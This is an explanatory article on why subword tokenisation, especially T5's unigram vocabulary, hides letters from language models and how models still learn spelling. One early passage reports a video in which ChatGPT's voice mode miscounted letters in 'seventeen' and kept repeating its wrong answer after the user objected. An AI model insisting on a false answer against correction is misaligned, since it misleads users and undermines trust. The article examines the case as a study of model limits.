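# How Subword Tokenisation Limits Letter-Level and Word-Level Tasks in Language Models such as T5

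## How T5 cuts text into tokens and what the tokens leave out

Subword tokenisation turns written text into the numbers a language model works on. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into chunks, or tokens, finds each one in a fixed list, the model's vocabulary, and passes its number on that list to the model. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into several tokens of a few letters each. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) put the usual vocabulary size at 30,000 to 300,000 tokens and noted that all leading language models still relied on subword tokenisation.

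Subword tokenisation works very well for most purposes. But the number that stands for a word contains no information about the word's spelling, which matters for tasks that depend on letters, such as counting them or putting them back in order.

In a video that circulated in September 2026, a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three, but the correct answer is four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the system then spelled the word aloud correctly, letter by letter, but still answered three and repeated that answer each time Husk objected. An OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one.

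In a case like this, the model may not have received the letters in a form it could use, or it may have received them but been unable to carry out the steps. A failure that disappears when the same letters are made explicit, with the task otherwise unchanged, is a tokenisation limit, and one that persists is a reasoning limit. The clip suggests a reasoning limit, since the letters were explicit by the time the system repeated its answer, but one exchange with a voice system can't settle much. A better test requires a model whose tokeniser and training are public, and a clear account of what the tokeniser passes to the model.

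### T5 and its vocabulary

T5, short for "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer", is such a model. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built it at Google, described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), and released the trained models, data and code. For every task, T5 takes text as input and produces text as output. For example, given "translate English to German: That is good.", it should produce "Das ist gut."

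T5 has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Each input token's number identifies one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the baseline version, and it is all the model receives about the token. The encoder passes the embeddings of the whole input through a stack of layers, in which each position takes in information from the others. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time, using the encoder's result and the tokens it has already written. To choose the next token, it scores its own internal list of numbers against every row of the same embedding table and turns the scores into probabilities.

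Raffel and colleagues pre-trained T5 to restore missing text. They removed a random 15% of the tokens in each passage and replaced each run of missing tokens with a numbered marker. For instance, they might remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", and T5 would have to output both runs, each after its marker. Fine-tuning then continues the training on example pairs from one task. Someone who wanted T5 to unscramble words would fine-tune it on jumbled words paired with their solutions.

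The vocabulary holds 32,000 pieces. Raffel and colleagues built it with SentencePiece, an open-source tokenisation program, from ten parts English web text to one part each of German, French and Romanian. They included the other three languages because they planned to test the model on translation. The embedding table has 32,128 rows because it also includes 100 of the markers and a few unused rows.

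SentencePiece offers two algorithms, byte-pair encoding (BPE) and the unigram tokeniser. T5 uses unigram, although sources differ on this. Hugging Face's *T5* page gives the tokeniser's type as unigram, and Meister (2025), in *UnigramLM*, also names T5 as a user of that algorithm. Raffel and colleagues write only of "WordPiece tokens" and cite the papers behind both algorithms. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, count Imagen, an image generator that uses T5's encoder, among the systems with BPE tokenisers. BPE is also worth describing briefly, because most newer models use it and the unigram method is easiest to understand by comparison with it.

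### Byte-pair encoding

Before subwords, a neural translation system typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not directly read or write any others. Cutting text into single characters would have solved this problem but made sequences much longer. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) offered a compromise by adapting byte-pair encoding (BPE), an old data-compression method. The procedure starts with every word as a string of characters. It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and counts again. Each round adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the procedure stops when the vocabulary reaches the developer's chosen size.

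Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* guide gives a small example of the counting. The training text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The most common pair is u+g, with 20 occurrences, so "ug" becomes a symbol. The next merge is u+n, with 16 occurrences. The third joins h to "ug", with 15, which makes the whole word "hug" a single symbol. To cut new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of a tokeniser trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", which cuts the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

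BPE is a greedy algorithm that makes the merge that looks best at each step and never undoes it. It produces exactly one segmentation, or way of cutting text into tokens, for each string. Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 are among the models that use BPE.

### The unigram tokeniser

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, wanted several segmentations of the same sentence, each with a probability, in order to train translation models on the variety. BPE could not supply the probabilities, so Kudo started from a simple statistical model of text. Every piece x in the vocabulary has a probability p(x), and all these probabilities add up to one. Pieces occur independently of each other. The probability of a segmentation into M pieces is then just a product:

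P(x₁, x₂, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

Words depend on their neighbours, so this assumption is wrong as a theory of language. But it only has to rank the ways of cutting a string, and it does that well enough.

Training has to find both the pieces and their probabilities, and finding the best combination of the two outright is intractable. Kudo therefore works down from a vocabulary that is far too big:

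1. Collect a large seed vocabulary, for instance every character in the training text together with the most frequent longer strings.
2. Keep the vocabulary fixed and adjust the probabilities so that the training text becomes as likely as possible. The likelihood of a sentence is the sum of P over all its possible segmentations, and the quantity to maximise is the sum of the logarithms of these likelihoods over all sentences.
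3. For each piece, work out how far that total would fall if the piece were gone.
4. Keep the most valuable pieces, say the top 80%, along with every single character, and return to step 2 until the vocabulary has shrunk to the desired size.

The second step uses a standard method called expectation-maximisation. Good estimates of the probabilities require counting how often each piece occurs, but the counts depend on how the text is cut, which depends on the probabilities. The method therefore starts with a guess at the probabilities and counts each piece in every possible segmentation, weighting each segmentation by its probability under the current guess.

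Meister illustrates this with the string "hat" and the vocabulary h, a, t, ha and at, which allows the segmentations h+a+t, ha+t and h+at. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the current probabilities are 0.2 for each single letter, 0.3 for "ha" and 0.1 for "at". Multiplying the piece probabilities gives 0.008, 0.06 and 0.02, so the three segmentations get 9%, 68% and 23% of the weight. The piece "ha" counts as 0.68 of an occurrence, and "a", which only the letter-by-letter segmentation uses, counts as 0.09. Dividing each count by the total of 2.09 gives the new probabilities. "Ha" rises from 0.3 to about 0.33, and "a" drops from 0.2 to about 0.04. The cycle then repeats with the new values. On a real corpus, the counts come from millions of words, and pieces that appear in likely segmentations of many words gain probability at the expense of the rest.

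Kudo's outline leaves many details open, and for years the only full specification was the SentencePiece source code, which Land and Pinter (2025) worked through in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*. By default, the program starts from a million seed pieces and runs two rounds of re-estimation between prunings, dropping any piece with an expected count below 0.5 along the way. To value a piece, it finds the best way to build the piece's string out of other pieces and calculates how much likelihood the text would lose if that substitute replaced the piece everywhere, rather than recomputing the likelihood of the whole corpus. Once the vocabulary is within about 10% of its target size, the program switches to a cruder rule, cutting the pieces with the lowest probabilities.

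Many of these settings matter very little. Land and Pinter varied the number of re-estimation rounds from one to five and the threshold from 0 to 10 and saw no consistent effect. Unigram and BPE tokenisers do, however, cut words in different places. With vocabularies of about T5's size and 300 megabytes of training text per language, the unigram method recovered 61% of the boundaries between the meaningful parts of English words, such as stem and ending, while BPE recovered 19%. The two needed almost the same number of tokens for the same text. These tokenisers were newly trained, not T5's own, but the result suggests that T5 cuts between stem and ending more often than a typical BPE model does.

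### Cutting "petals" and cutting its letters in another order

Once the vocabulary and the probabilities are set, the tokeniser cuts a string by finding the segmentation whose pieces have the largest product of probabilities. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the string's length. A six-letter word has up to 32, and a sentence has far too many to list. *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022) describes how SentencePiece finds the best one without listing them all. SentencePiece first builds a network of every vocabulary piece that matches part of the string, in which each route from beginning to end is a possible segmentation. It then runs a Viterbi search, which moves through the string from left to right and keeps only the best route to each position. It can safely discard the other routes because a worse route to any position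 can't be part of the best route to the end.

The word "petals" can serve as an example, with an invented vocabulary in which "petal" has probability 0.0004, "s" 0.02, "pet" 0.001, "als" 0.0005, "et" 0.004, "al" 0.005 and "ps" 0.001. Every other single letter has 0.01. (Real SentencePiece output would also mark the space before the word, but that doesn't affect this example.) The best route to the end of "pet" is the single piece "pet", at 0.001. The best route to the end of "petal" is the single piece "petal", at 0.0004, compared with 0.000005 for pet+al. To reach the end of the word, the search can add "s" to "petal" or "als" to "pet", and it chooses petal+s because that is 16 times as probable as pet+als.

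When the same six letters are in the order "etalps", the pieces "petal", "pet" and "als" no longer match, so the search can use only other pieces.

| String | Segmentation | Product |
|---|---|---|
| petals | **petal + s** | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| petals | pet + als | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| petals | pet + al + s | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| etalps | **et + al + ps** | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| etalps | et + al + p + s | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The chosen segmentations have no token in common. The "s" that ends both strings is a token of its own in one and half of "ps" in the other. A person can compare the two strings letter by letter and see that they match. The model gets two numbers for one string and three different numbers for the other, and nothing in the numbers shows that they stand for the same letters.

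The toy vocabulary also illustrates the pruning rule. Suppose the seed vocabulary had contained "petals" as a piece with a probability near 0.000008. The substitute petal+s is just as probable, so removing "petals" would barely lower the likelihood of the training text, and the pruning step would probably remove it. A plural stays in the vocabulary as a single piece only if it is more common than the probabilities of its parts predict.

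Kudo shows that the same letters in the same order can produce different token numbers. In that paper's vocabulary, cutting "Hello World" after "Hell" gives 13586, 137, 255, while cutting it after the H gives 320, 7363, 255. The two sequences share only the number for "world", and a translation model handles them as completely different inputs. A tokeniser normally uses its best segmentation, so this mismatch rarely occurs. Scrambling the letters causes it every time, because the new order has to be cut into different pieces.

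### Why a token number carries no spelling

T5 can't get information about spelling from the token numbers themselves, even if words with similar spellings have numbers close together. If we shuffled the vocabulary of a trained T5, so that "petal" got the number that used to belong to "Tuesday", and moved each row of the embedding table along with its token, the tokeniser would produce different numbers for any text. But each number would pick out the same row as before, so the encoder would receive the same embeddings in the same order.

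Let π be the reshuffling of token numbers, E the old table and E′ the new one, so that E′[π(i)] = E[i] for every token i. An input x₁, x₂, … becomes π(x₁), π(x₂), …, and at each position t the model looks up E′[π(xₜ)], which equals E[xₜ]. To choose an output token, T5 scores each candidate by taking the dot product of h, the decoder's final list of numbers, and that token's row in the table. The renumbered token gets the same score as before, since h·E′[π(i)] = h·E[i]. The model therefore chooses the same token under its new number, and the tokeniser turns it back into the same text. The reshuffling doesn't change what T5 can do with letters.

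The rows of the table start as random numbers, so before training the row for "petal" has no more to do with the letters p, e, t, a and l than the row for "Tuesday" does. If someone replaced the string behind every token with gibberish and respelled the whole training corpus to match, keeping the cuts in the same places, T5 would train on the same sequence of numbers and end up as the same model. Any information T5 has about spelling must therefore come from which tokens appear near which others. In ordinary text, for example, the token for "petal" sometimes appears near single-letter tokens that spell it out, and it often appears directly before "s".

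Two details of T5's design limit its evidence about the letters inside a token. First, the model represents position by how many tokens apart two items are, up to a distance of 128 (Raffel et al.). A letter inside a token has no position of its own, so "the third letter of petal" doesn't correspond to any place in the input. Second, the training objective rewards only the probability that the model gives to the correct token. When the missing word is "petal", probability given to "pedal" is penalised as much as the same probability given to "tractor", even though "pedal" is only one letter off.

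### Hidden from the model, present in the sequence

None of this means that the tokeniser destroys the spelling. Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, designed the program so that the text can always be recovered, and they state the guarantee as an equation:

Decode(Encode(Normalize(text))) = Normalize(text)

Some information is lost before the text is cut, during a clean-up step called normalisation. By default, this step merges characters that Unicode, the standard catalogue of written characters, treats as equivalent. For example, it turns the wide Latin letters that appear in Japanese text into ordinary ones. Information is also lost when characters aren't in the vocabulary, because they all become the same "unknown" token, which doesn't record the original character. In T5's case, the curly bracket may well be one of these characters, because Raffel and colleagues discarded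 every page that contained one from the English text on which they mainly built the vocabulary. For ordinary English words, though, the token sequence and the vocabulary list together determine every letter.

The model doesn't have the list that shows which letters each token stands for. Minixhofer and colleagues write that information about the characters within a token "is lost", which is a fair description of what T5 receives. But anyone who has the list can recover the letters without error using a few lines of code. Since each token always stands for the same letters, a model can in principle learn the spelling of every entry during training as a separate fact, much as people learn the capitals of countries.

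Liu and colleagues call a model character-blind if it receives no direct signal about the characters in its input, and character-aware if it does. T5 is character-blind, while a model that reads text as bytes, which for English means one letter at a time, is character-aware. The terms describe only the input, so a character-blind model may still have learned a good deal of spelling during training.

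The same limitation appears indirectly in Imagen, which draws pictures from written descriptions and relies on T5's encoder to interpret them. When Liu and colleagues gave it prompts that called for lettering, most of the sample pictures they show had misspelled words or malformed letters, including the double f in "coffee". A single picture isn't enough to tell whether such an error comes from poor drawing or from missing spelling information, but the part of Imagen that draws depends on an encoder that does not receive the individual letters as input.

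### Common words are the most opaque

Tokenisation hides letters most in the words people use most. BPE merges the most frequent pairs first and keeps merging until a common word is one symbol. The unigram tokeniser compares the probability of the whole word with the product of its pieces' probabilities, and multiplying small probabilities gives a much smaller one. With the invented figures above, "petal" as one piece is 80 times as probable as "pet" + "al", although "petal" is the rarest of the three pieces. A common word that has its own vocabulary entry will therefore nearly always stay whole.

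Liu and colleagues ranked English words by frequency and found that 87% of those in the top 1% were single tokens in T5. For each of these words, the model gets one number that carries no information about the letters. Words in the middle of the range tend to break into a few common tokens, which give the model some information about their spelling. T5 spells the most common words worst, which matches this pattern.

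Newer vocabularies are mostly larger and can hold more words as single tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares many tokenisers. The 28-letter word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens in T5, six in GPT-5 and five in Gemini and Grok. Over the 5,000 most frequent English words, the tokenisers of Claude and Gemini average well under one and a third tokens per word. For words drawn at random from a large English dictionary, the tokenisers tested need between two and three. So the gap between common and rare words persists in current models, and a common word is if anything more likely to be a single token than it was in 2019.

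Even when a rare word is split into single letters, those letters are tokens with arbitrary numbers like all the others. The token "s" has no built-in connection to the s inside "ps". A model has to learn that connection from how the tokens are used, just as it has to learn which letters "petal" contains. Finer cuts do leave fewer letters to account for in each token, and single-letter tokens recur in a great many words, which gives the model more chances to learn how they behave. In the invented segmentation petal+s, the last letter of "petals" is a separate token at the end of the input, whereas the model can identify the last letter of "petal" only if it has already learned it.

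## Word boundaries and tasks on whole words

A model can find the start of a word much more easily than the letters inside it, because tokenisers treat the space as a character and usually attach it to the word that follows. SentencePiece replaces every space with the symbol "▁" before splitting the text into tokens. Kudo and Richardson show "Hello world." split into "▁He", "ll", "o", "▁world" and ".". The tokens that begin with "▁" start new words, and the others continue the text before them.

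In T5 this works even for the first word of a text, which has no space in front of it. SentencePiece adds a space before the input by default, according to its documentation, so a word gets the same token at the start of a text as in the middle. The forum thread *2 tokens for one character in T5* shows that "Onomatopoeia" on its own becomes ▁On + omato + p + o + e + i + a. It also shows that the bar can be a separate token, since "1" is the single token ▁1 but "0" is ▁ + 0. The difference probably comes from a quirk of the text that Google built the vocabulary on.

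Unlike T5's tokeniser, that of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, encodes a word one way at the beginning of a text and another way after a space, according to Hugging Face's documentation. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) notes that many modern tokenisers likewise have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space before it. The two tokens have unrelated numbers, so the model has to learn that they stand for the same word. T5 has a milder version of this problem. Its bar records a space, so a word directly after a bracket or an opening quotation mark has no bar.

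A token's number encodes neither its letters nor the bar that marks the start of a word, so the model has to learn which tokens start a word. But this is only one yes-or-no fact per token, and ordinary text provides plenty of evidence for it, since a piece like "omato" appears after very few other tokens.

### The spaces and line breaks that T5 loses

SentencePiece's clean-up step, normalisation, also changes spacing. The default settings reduce any run of spaces to one and remove spaces at both ends of the text. SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* also lists some extra treatment of spaces as part of the default rule, and each trained tokeniser stores its rule in its own file.

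T5 follows this pattern and loses line breaks too. Tk-Instruct is a set of instruction-following models based on T5. In *tokenizer newline issue and incorrect model card*, a discussion started by ischlag, its developers confirmed that the line break isn't in T5's original vocabulary and that the tokeniser replaces it with a space. They had trained their models without any special handling, so the line breaks in their prompt template never reached the model.

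This loss is worse than the loss of spelling, because a model can learn how tokens are spelled. T5 receives the same tokens for a ten-line poem whether it is written in lines or as one paragraph, so no amount of training could teach it to count the lines. *TokSuite* also confirms that T5's tokeniser can't represent curly brackets, which makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages.

Developers can add the missing symbols to the vocabulary, but the model then has to learn them through further training. *GIRT-Model* (2024), which fine-tunes T5 to write templates for software issue reports, added tokens for the line break and for a comment marker that T5 had been turning into the "unknown" token. When ischlag added tokens for line breaks and tabs, the decoded text had an extra space after them.

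### Counting, moving and searching for words

To count words, T5 has to count the tokens that begin with the bar. "Onomatopoeia" is seven tokens but has only one bar. A few cases are awkward, such as a dash with a space on either side, which has a bar but isn't a word. Contractions vary between tokenisers. GPT-2 always splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the tokeniser of BLOOM, a multilingual model, can keep it whole. Mostly, though, the tokens mark the word boundaries, and the model only has to keep a tally.

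Reversing the order of words or swapping them doesn't require knowing how they are spelled. If "dogs chase cats" is three tokens in T5, the reversed sentence is the same three tokens in the opposite order. A word made of several tokens has to move as a block, with its tokens kept in order, and the bar shows where each block begins. The task is slightly harder in GPT-2 because "dogs" gains a leading space when it moves from the start of the sentence, and "cats" loses one. Two of the three tokens therefore change, and the model must have learned which tokens with and without a space represent the same word.

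Taking initials is partly a letter task. The bar (▁) marks where each initial is, but the letter is inside the token. To give the initial of "Onomatopoeia", the model must have learned that ▁On begins with O. The task requires only one letter per word rather than a full spelling.

Finding a word hidden across a word boundary is entirely a letter-level task. "Somber text" contains "bert", a language model that Google released in 2018. If the tokens are ▁somber and ▁text, nothing in the input corresponds to "bert". To find it, the model must join the last three letters of one token to the first letter of the next, which requires information about how both tokens are spelled.

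Separating words written without a space is hard for a similar reason. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). Without the space, Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits it into gü + ns + ay + ısı. The token "ns" contains the end of the first word and the start of the second, so the model can find the boundary only if it has learned how that token is spelled.

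### The prompt boundary problem

Word boundaries cause a different kind of trouble when a model continues a text that stops partway through a word. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, call this the prompt boundary problem and demonstrate it with OLMo2-1B, a small open model:

1. The user types "Hello wor" and expects the model to add "ld".
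2. The tokeniser has to cut what is there, so it produces Hello + ▁wor.
3. In the training text, "Hello world" was always Hello + ▁world. The model has never had an example of ▁wor followed by "ld".
4. It therefore gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. If the prompt is only "Hello", it gives ▁world a probability of 0.03, which is sixty times as much.

Typing more of the word has made the model less likely to complete it. When Hayase and colleagues let the model continue with its most probable tokens, it wrote "l" and then a comma.

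The underlying cause is that a tokeniser uses later text to decide where to cut. Minixhofer and colleagues point out that there is a token boundary after the r in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". A boundary after "Wor" is therefore evidence to the model that the word will not be "World". Similarly, a space at the end of a prompt becomes its own token, although in training it was normally part of the next word's token. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* notes that one added space can change a model's output dramatically.

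T5 mostly avoids this problem because its tokeniser strips a final space and its decoder writes the answer from scratch instead of extending the input. The problem most affects models that continue a text, as most current language models do. Programmers run into it when they ask for a completion in the middle of a variable name. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, it can arise even when the prompt ends with a complete word.

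What the user wants is a probability over text, whichever way the tokeniser cuts it:

P(completion | prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + completion) / P(text begins with prompt)

In the example, the top of the fraction includes the 0.03 for ▁world. Suppose all words beginning with "wor" have a combined probability of 0.04 after "Hello" (an invented figure). Then the chance that "wor" continues with "ld" is at least 0.03 / 0.04, or 75%.

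ByteSampler, a method by Hayase and colleagues, calculates this from an existing model without retraining it. It lists every token sequence that the tokeniser can produce and that covers the prompt, allowing the last token to run past the end of the prompt. For "Hello wor", the list includes Hello + ▁world and Hello + ▁work. The model assigns each sequence a probability, and ByteSampler draws one in proportion to its probability and continues from there as normal. Alternatively, it can generate text one byte at a time by adding up the probabilities of all sequences with the same next byte.

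The list stays short because only the last few tokens of a prompt are uncertain. With BPE, a sequence is valid if every neighbouring pair of tokens in it is valid, so the check is quick. On random passages of 100 characters, the method needed 0.72 tokens of computation on top of the usual 23.5.

To measure the benefit, Hayase and colleagues cut 100,000 documents at random points and had a model predict the next character. They compared ByteSampler with "token healing", which deletes the last token of the prompt and lets the model rewrite it, allowing only tokens that match the deleted text. They also tested versions of token healing that delete more tokens.

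| Method | English (OLMo2-1B) | Chinese (Qwen3-1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Token healing | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Backing up two tokens | 76.3% | 49.6% |
| Backing up four tokens | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

ByteSampler reduces the number of bits needed to encode each character of English from 6.94 with the uncorrected model to 0.87. The gain would be smaller on ordinary prompts, because a random cut lands inside a word about 80% of the time, far more often than an ordinary prompt does. Better evidence that the method works is that its score is close to the 0.85 bits the original model needs when it predicts whole tokens from a proper boundary. The model could therefore already make the right predictions, but the forced cut hid them.

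ByteSampler doesn't work for T5 because its shortcut of checking neighbouring pairs fails for unigram tokenisers such as T5's. It also doesn't teach a model spelling. Altıntaş and colleagues tried token healing and a related byte-level method on questions with misspellings and other disturbances, and found only limited improvement.

### How probable is a word?

Researchers often want the probability a model assigns to a word, for instance to compare it with how long people take to read that word. They usually calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the word's tokens. Oh and Schuler (2024) show in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* that this gives wrong probabilities when the space is at the front of a token, because the product leaves out the probability that the word ends there.

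Their example compares "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into ▁mat + ron, while "mat" is the single token ▁mat. The probability of "matron" is the probability of ▁mat times the probability that ron follows it, which is at most one, so "matron" can never be more probable than "mat", even though it makes more sense in the sentence.

Suppose, for illustration, that ▁mat has a probability of 0.010 and "ron" follows it 90% of the time. The usual method gives 0.010 for "mat" and 0.009 for "matron", a total of 0.019, even though both words have to share the 0.010 given to ▁mat. The total over all words can therefore exceed one. The method also counts some of the surprisal of "mat" towards the next word. If that word is "in", its probability has to come from the 10% that "ron" leaves.

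The correction moves the space from the front of the word to the end:

corrected P(word) = P(word) × P(space next, after the word) / P(space next, before the word)

The probability that a space comes next is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin with a space. In the example, a space follows ▁mat at most 10% of the time. If a space was certain before the word, the probability of "mat" drops to 0.001 or less, while that of "matron" stays near 0.009, provided a space almost always follows it.

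The correction's effect on reading research is less clear. Oh and Schuler applied it to "garden-path" sentences, such as "When the guests left the room turned quiet", in which readers first take "the room" as the object of "left". Language models were already known to underestimate how much such sentences slow people down, and the corrected estimates were even lower on the words after the point where the first reading fails. The correction also made the models' predictions fit worse on two collections of reading times for ordinary text. Pimentel and Meister, who independently proposed the same correction in 2024, found small improvements on the same two collections. Oh and Schuler suspect the results differ because the two analyses used different statistical models. The correction is justified either way, because the uncorrected probabilities add up to more than one.

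*On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers should convert the model's predictions into probabilities over characters and use these to calculate how surprising any stretch of text is. The results would then not depend on where the tokeniser puts spaces.

### Tokens that span several words

Most tokenisers split text at spaces before they learn any merges, so "New York" can't be a single token. The tokeniser in *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) learns ordinary subwords first, then starts merging across spaces once the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. It splits "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." into 7 tokens, compared with 13 for ordinary BPE. With a vocabulary of 200,000, it needed up to 33% fewer tokens for the same text.

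They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models with the same amount of computation, changing only the tokeniser. The SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% over 30 tasks, against 39.8% for the BPE model, and needed 27% less computation to run. Building such a tokeniser used to be slow and take a lot of memory, but Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026), in *Faster Superword Tokenization*, made it more than 600 times faster, cutting the time for a gigabyte of text to about ten minutes.

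Merging across spaces hides word boundaries just as ordinary tokens hide letters. If "by the way" is one token, a model can count its three words only if it has learned that the token contains three. On CUTE, a benchmark of letter and word manipulation, the score was 31.3% without merging across spaces and 32.6% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. This is weak evidence that merging doesn't harm word tasks, since the score combines both kinds of task and both models did badly.

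The only significant loss was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.6%. The prompt boundary problem might contribute, because the passage stops where a multi-word token could have continued. But the SuperBPE model was ahead on LAMBADA for most of training and dropped only at the end, which the prompt boundary problem alone wouldn't explain.

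### Hidden boundaries or too many steps

When a model with ordinary tokens miscounts or misorders words, the error is more likely to come from having to keep track of many items than from the tokens. The tokens mark nearly every word boundary, and the model can move words around without knowing how to spell them. Tasks involving initials or hidden words are different because they depend on letters the model doesn't receive.

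*TokSuite* offers some indirect evidence. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenisers and tested them on easy factual questions whose text had been altered in various ways. In English, the models lost an average of 15% of their accuracy when the text contained typing errors, missing spaces and similar noise. The model that read single bytes lost 14%, so access to every character barely helped. The model with the TokenMonster tokeniser, which treats "hello" the same with or without a space before it, lost only 10%. In the other languages, both models lost 18%, compared with an average of 21%. However, answering these questions doesn't require a model to count or rearrange anything.

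Word-counting errors can increase with length even if a model's only fault is misjudging word boundaries, so a direct test has to show more than that increase. A model that misjudges one boundary in a hundred and makes no other mistake would count correctly on only about 60% of fifty-word texts, if a single wrong boundary spoils the answer. A fairer comparison uses lists with the same number of words, some made of single-token words and others of words that the tokeniser splits. If the model does equally well on both but still fails as the lists get longer, the difficulty is in the number of steps.

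## How models learn the spelling of tokens

A character-blind model can learn spelling because ordinary text contains a lot of indirect evidence about it. Much of this evidence comes from the different ways tokenisers split related words. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has a single token for "dictionary" when a space comes before it. Without the space, its tokeniser produces d + ictionary. The plural becomes diction + aries after a space and d + iction + aries without one, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes d + icion + ary. All five strings appear in similar contexts, so a model predicts text better if it treats them alike. It could learn each match separately, but learning which letters each token contains also lets it handle versions it has never encountered.

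Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) proposed this explanation in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it*. To check whether such variation is common enough to matter, they searched a sixth of GPT-J's training text for 466 common long words and found an average of 213 different segmentations per word. Capital letters and preceding spaces account for fewer than 20 of these, and most of the others probably come from misspellings.

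Some text gives more direct evidence of spelling. Writers sometimes put spaces or dashes between a word's letters. Alphabetical lists group words that begin with the same letters, rhyming verse pairs words with similar endings, and dictionaries show how words sound. Liu and colleagues name several of these as possible sources but didn't test which ones matter.

Models can also use a word's grammar and meaning to guess its letters. Only about 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognises an adverb can guess that it contains one. Such guesses are sometimes wrong. When Liu and colleagues had image generators write irregular past tenses, those that relied on T5's encoder added a false "-ed" in 11% of the pictures, as in "fighted" for "fought", while those with a byte-level encoder never did.

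### Spelling information in the embeddings

Researchers test how much spelling a model has learned with probes, which are small models trained to extract information from the larger model's internal numbers. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, built a probe called SpellingBee that receives a token's embedding and writes out the token's letters in order. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8% of the test tokens correctly from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large and 32.9% from those of GPT2-Medium, two models with about 350 million parameters each. It spelled none correctly when given random numbers instead of embeddings, so it can't have succeeded just by learning what English words usually look like.

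Some of the probe's correct spellings came from training on related words, since a probe that has learned to spell "dog" can easily spell "dogs". Itzhak and Levy therefore removed the 20 tokens most similar to each test token from the training data, along with other forms of the same word. The scores fell to 17.7% and 16.5%. The probe nearly always misspelled tokens of six or more letters. Many of its wrong answers were close, such as "Redd" for "Reed" and "breach" for "break", but others, such as "wive" for "find", were not.

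Even these scores may understate what the embeddings contain. CharacterBERT computes its embeddings from the letters of each word, yet it scored only 12.9% on a version of the strict test limited to whole words, compared with 9.9% for the character-blind RoBERTa-Base. A low score can therefore mean that the probe failed to extract spelling information that went into the embedding.

Kaushal and Mahowald studied an easier task, using a token's embedding to predict whether the token contains a particular letter. They trained a separate classifier for each letter of the alphabet, using equal numbers of tokens with and without it, and kept all forms of a word together in either the training or the test data. They scored the classifiers by F1, which penalises both missed letters and false alarms and is about 50 for guessing. GPT-J's embeddings scored 93.7, those of the smallest GPT-2 model 84.3,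 and GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, 67.6. Random numbers used in place of embeddings scored 48.4.

The score of 94 is compatible with the finding that only a third of tokens were spelled correctly. If a probe answered each of the 26 letter questions correctly 94% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the full set of letters right for only about 20% of tokens. Its answers also wouldn't give the order of the letters, so they couldn't distinguish "petal", "plate" and "pleat", which contain the same letters.

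### Testing where the spelling comes from

Kaushal and Mahowald tested several explanations of how GPT-J learns spelling. Their probe detected 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters, and it still beat chance on letters ten or more places into a token. This suggests that alphabetical lists are not the main source, since they would make the first letter much easier to detect than the rest. The probe also did slightly better on rarer tokens, which is evidence against the main source being words that people had spelled out, since common tokens should then do best. (Itzhak and Levy found that common tokens did better in RoBERTa, but common tokens are also shorter, so the effects of frequency and length are hard to separate.) A classifier given only grammatical information, such as the probability that a token is an adverb or a person's name, reached an F1 of 61, so grammar helps but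 explains only a small part of the result.

One experiment tested whether varied segmentation helps models learn the spelling of tokens. It trained new embeddings on 1.1 billion characters of text with CBOW, a simple method that learns to predict a word from its neighbours. Some versions of the text replaced the normal segmentation of a certain share of words with a random split into two valid tokens, so that "schematics" might become schema + tics instead of sche + mat + ics.

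| Share of words with a random cut | F1 for detecting letters |
|---|---|
| None | 63.2 |
| 5% | 66.0 |
| 10% | 65.6 |
| 20% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 62.3 |

A little variation in tokenisation made the letters easier to detect, but a lot made them harder to detect, probably because each token then appeared too rarely in such a small corpus. The experiment supports the explanation, but the gain is under three points and even the best score is far below GPT-J's. Kaushal and Mahowald didn't repeat the experiment with a large language model, so it is unclear how much of GPT-J's spelling ability comes from this variation.

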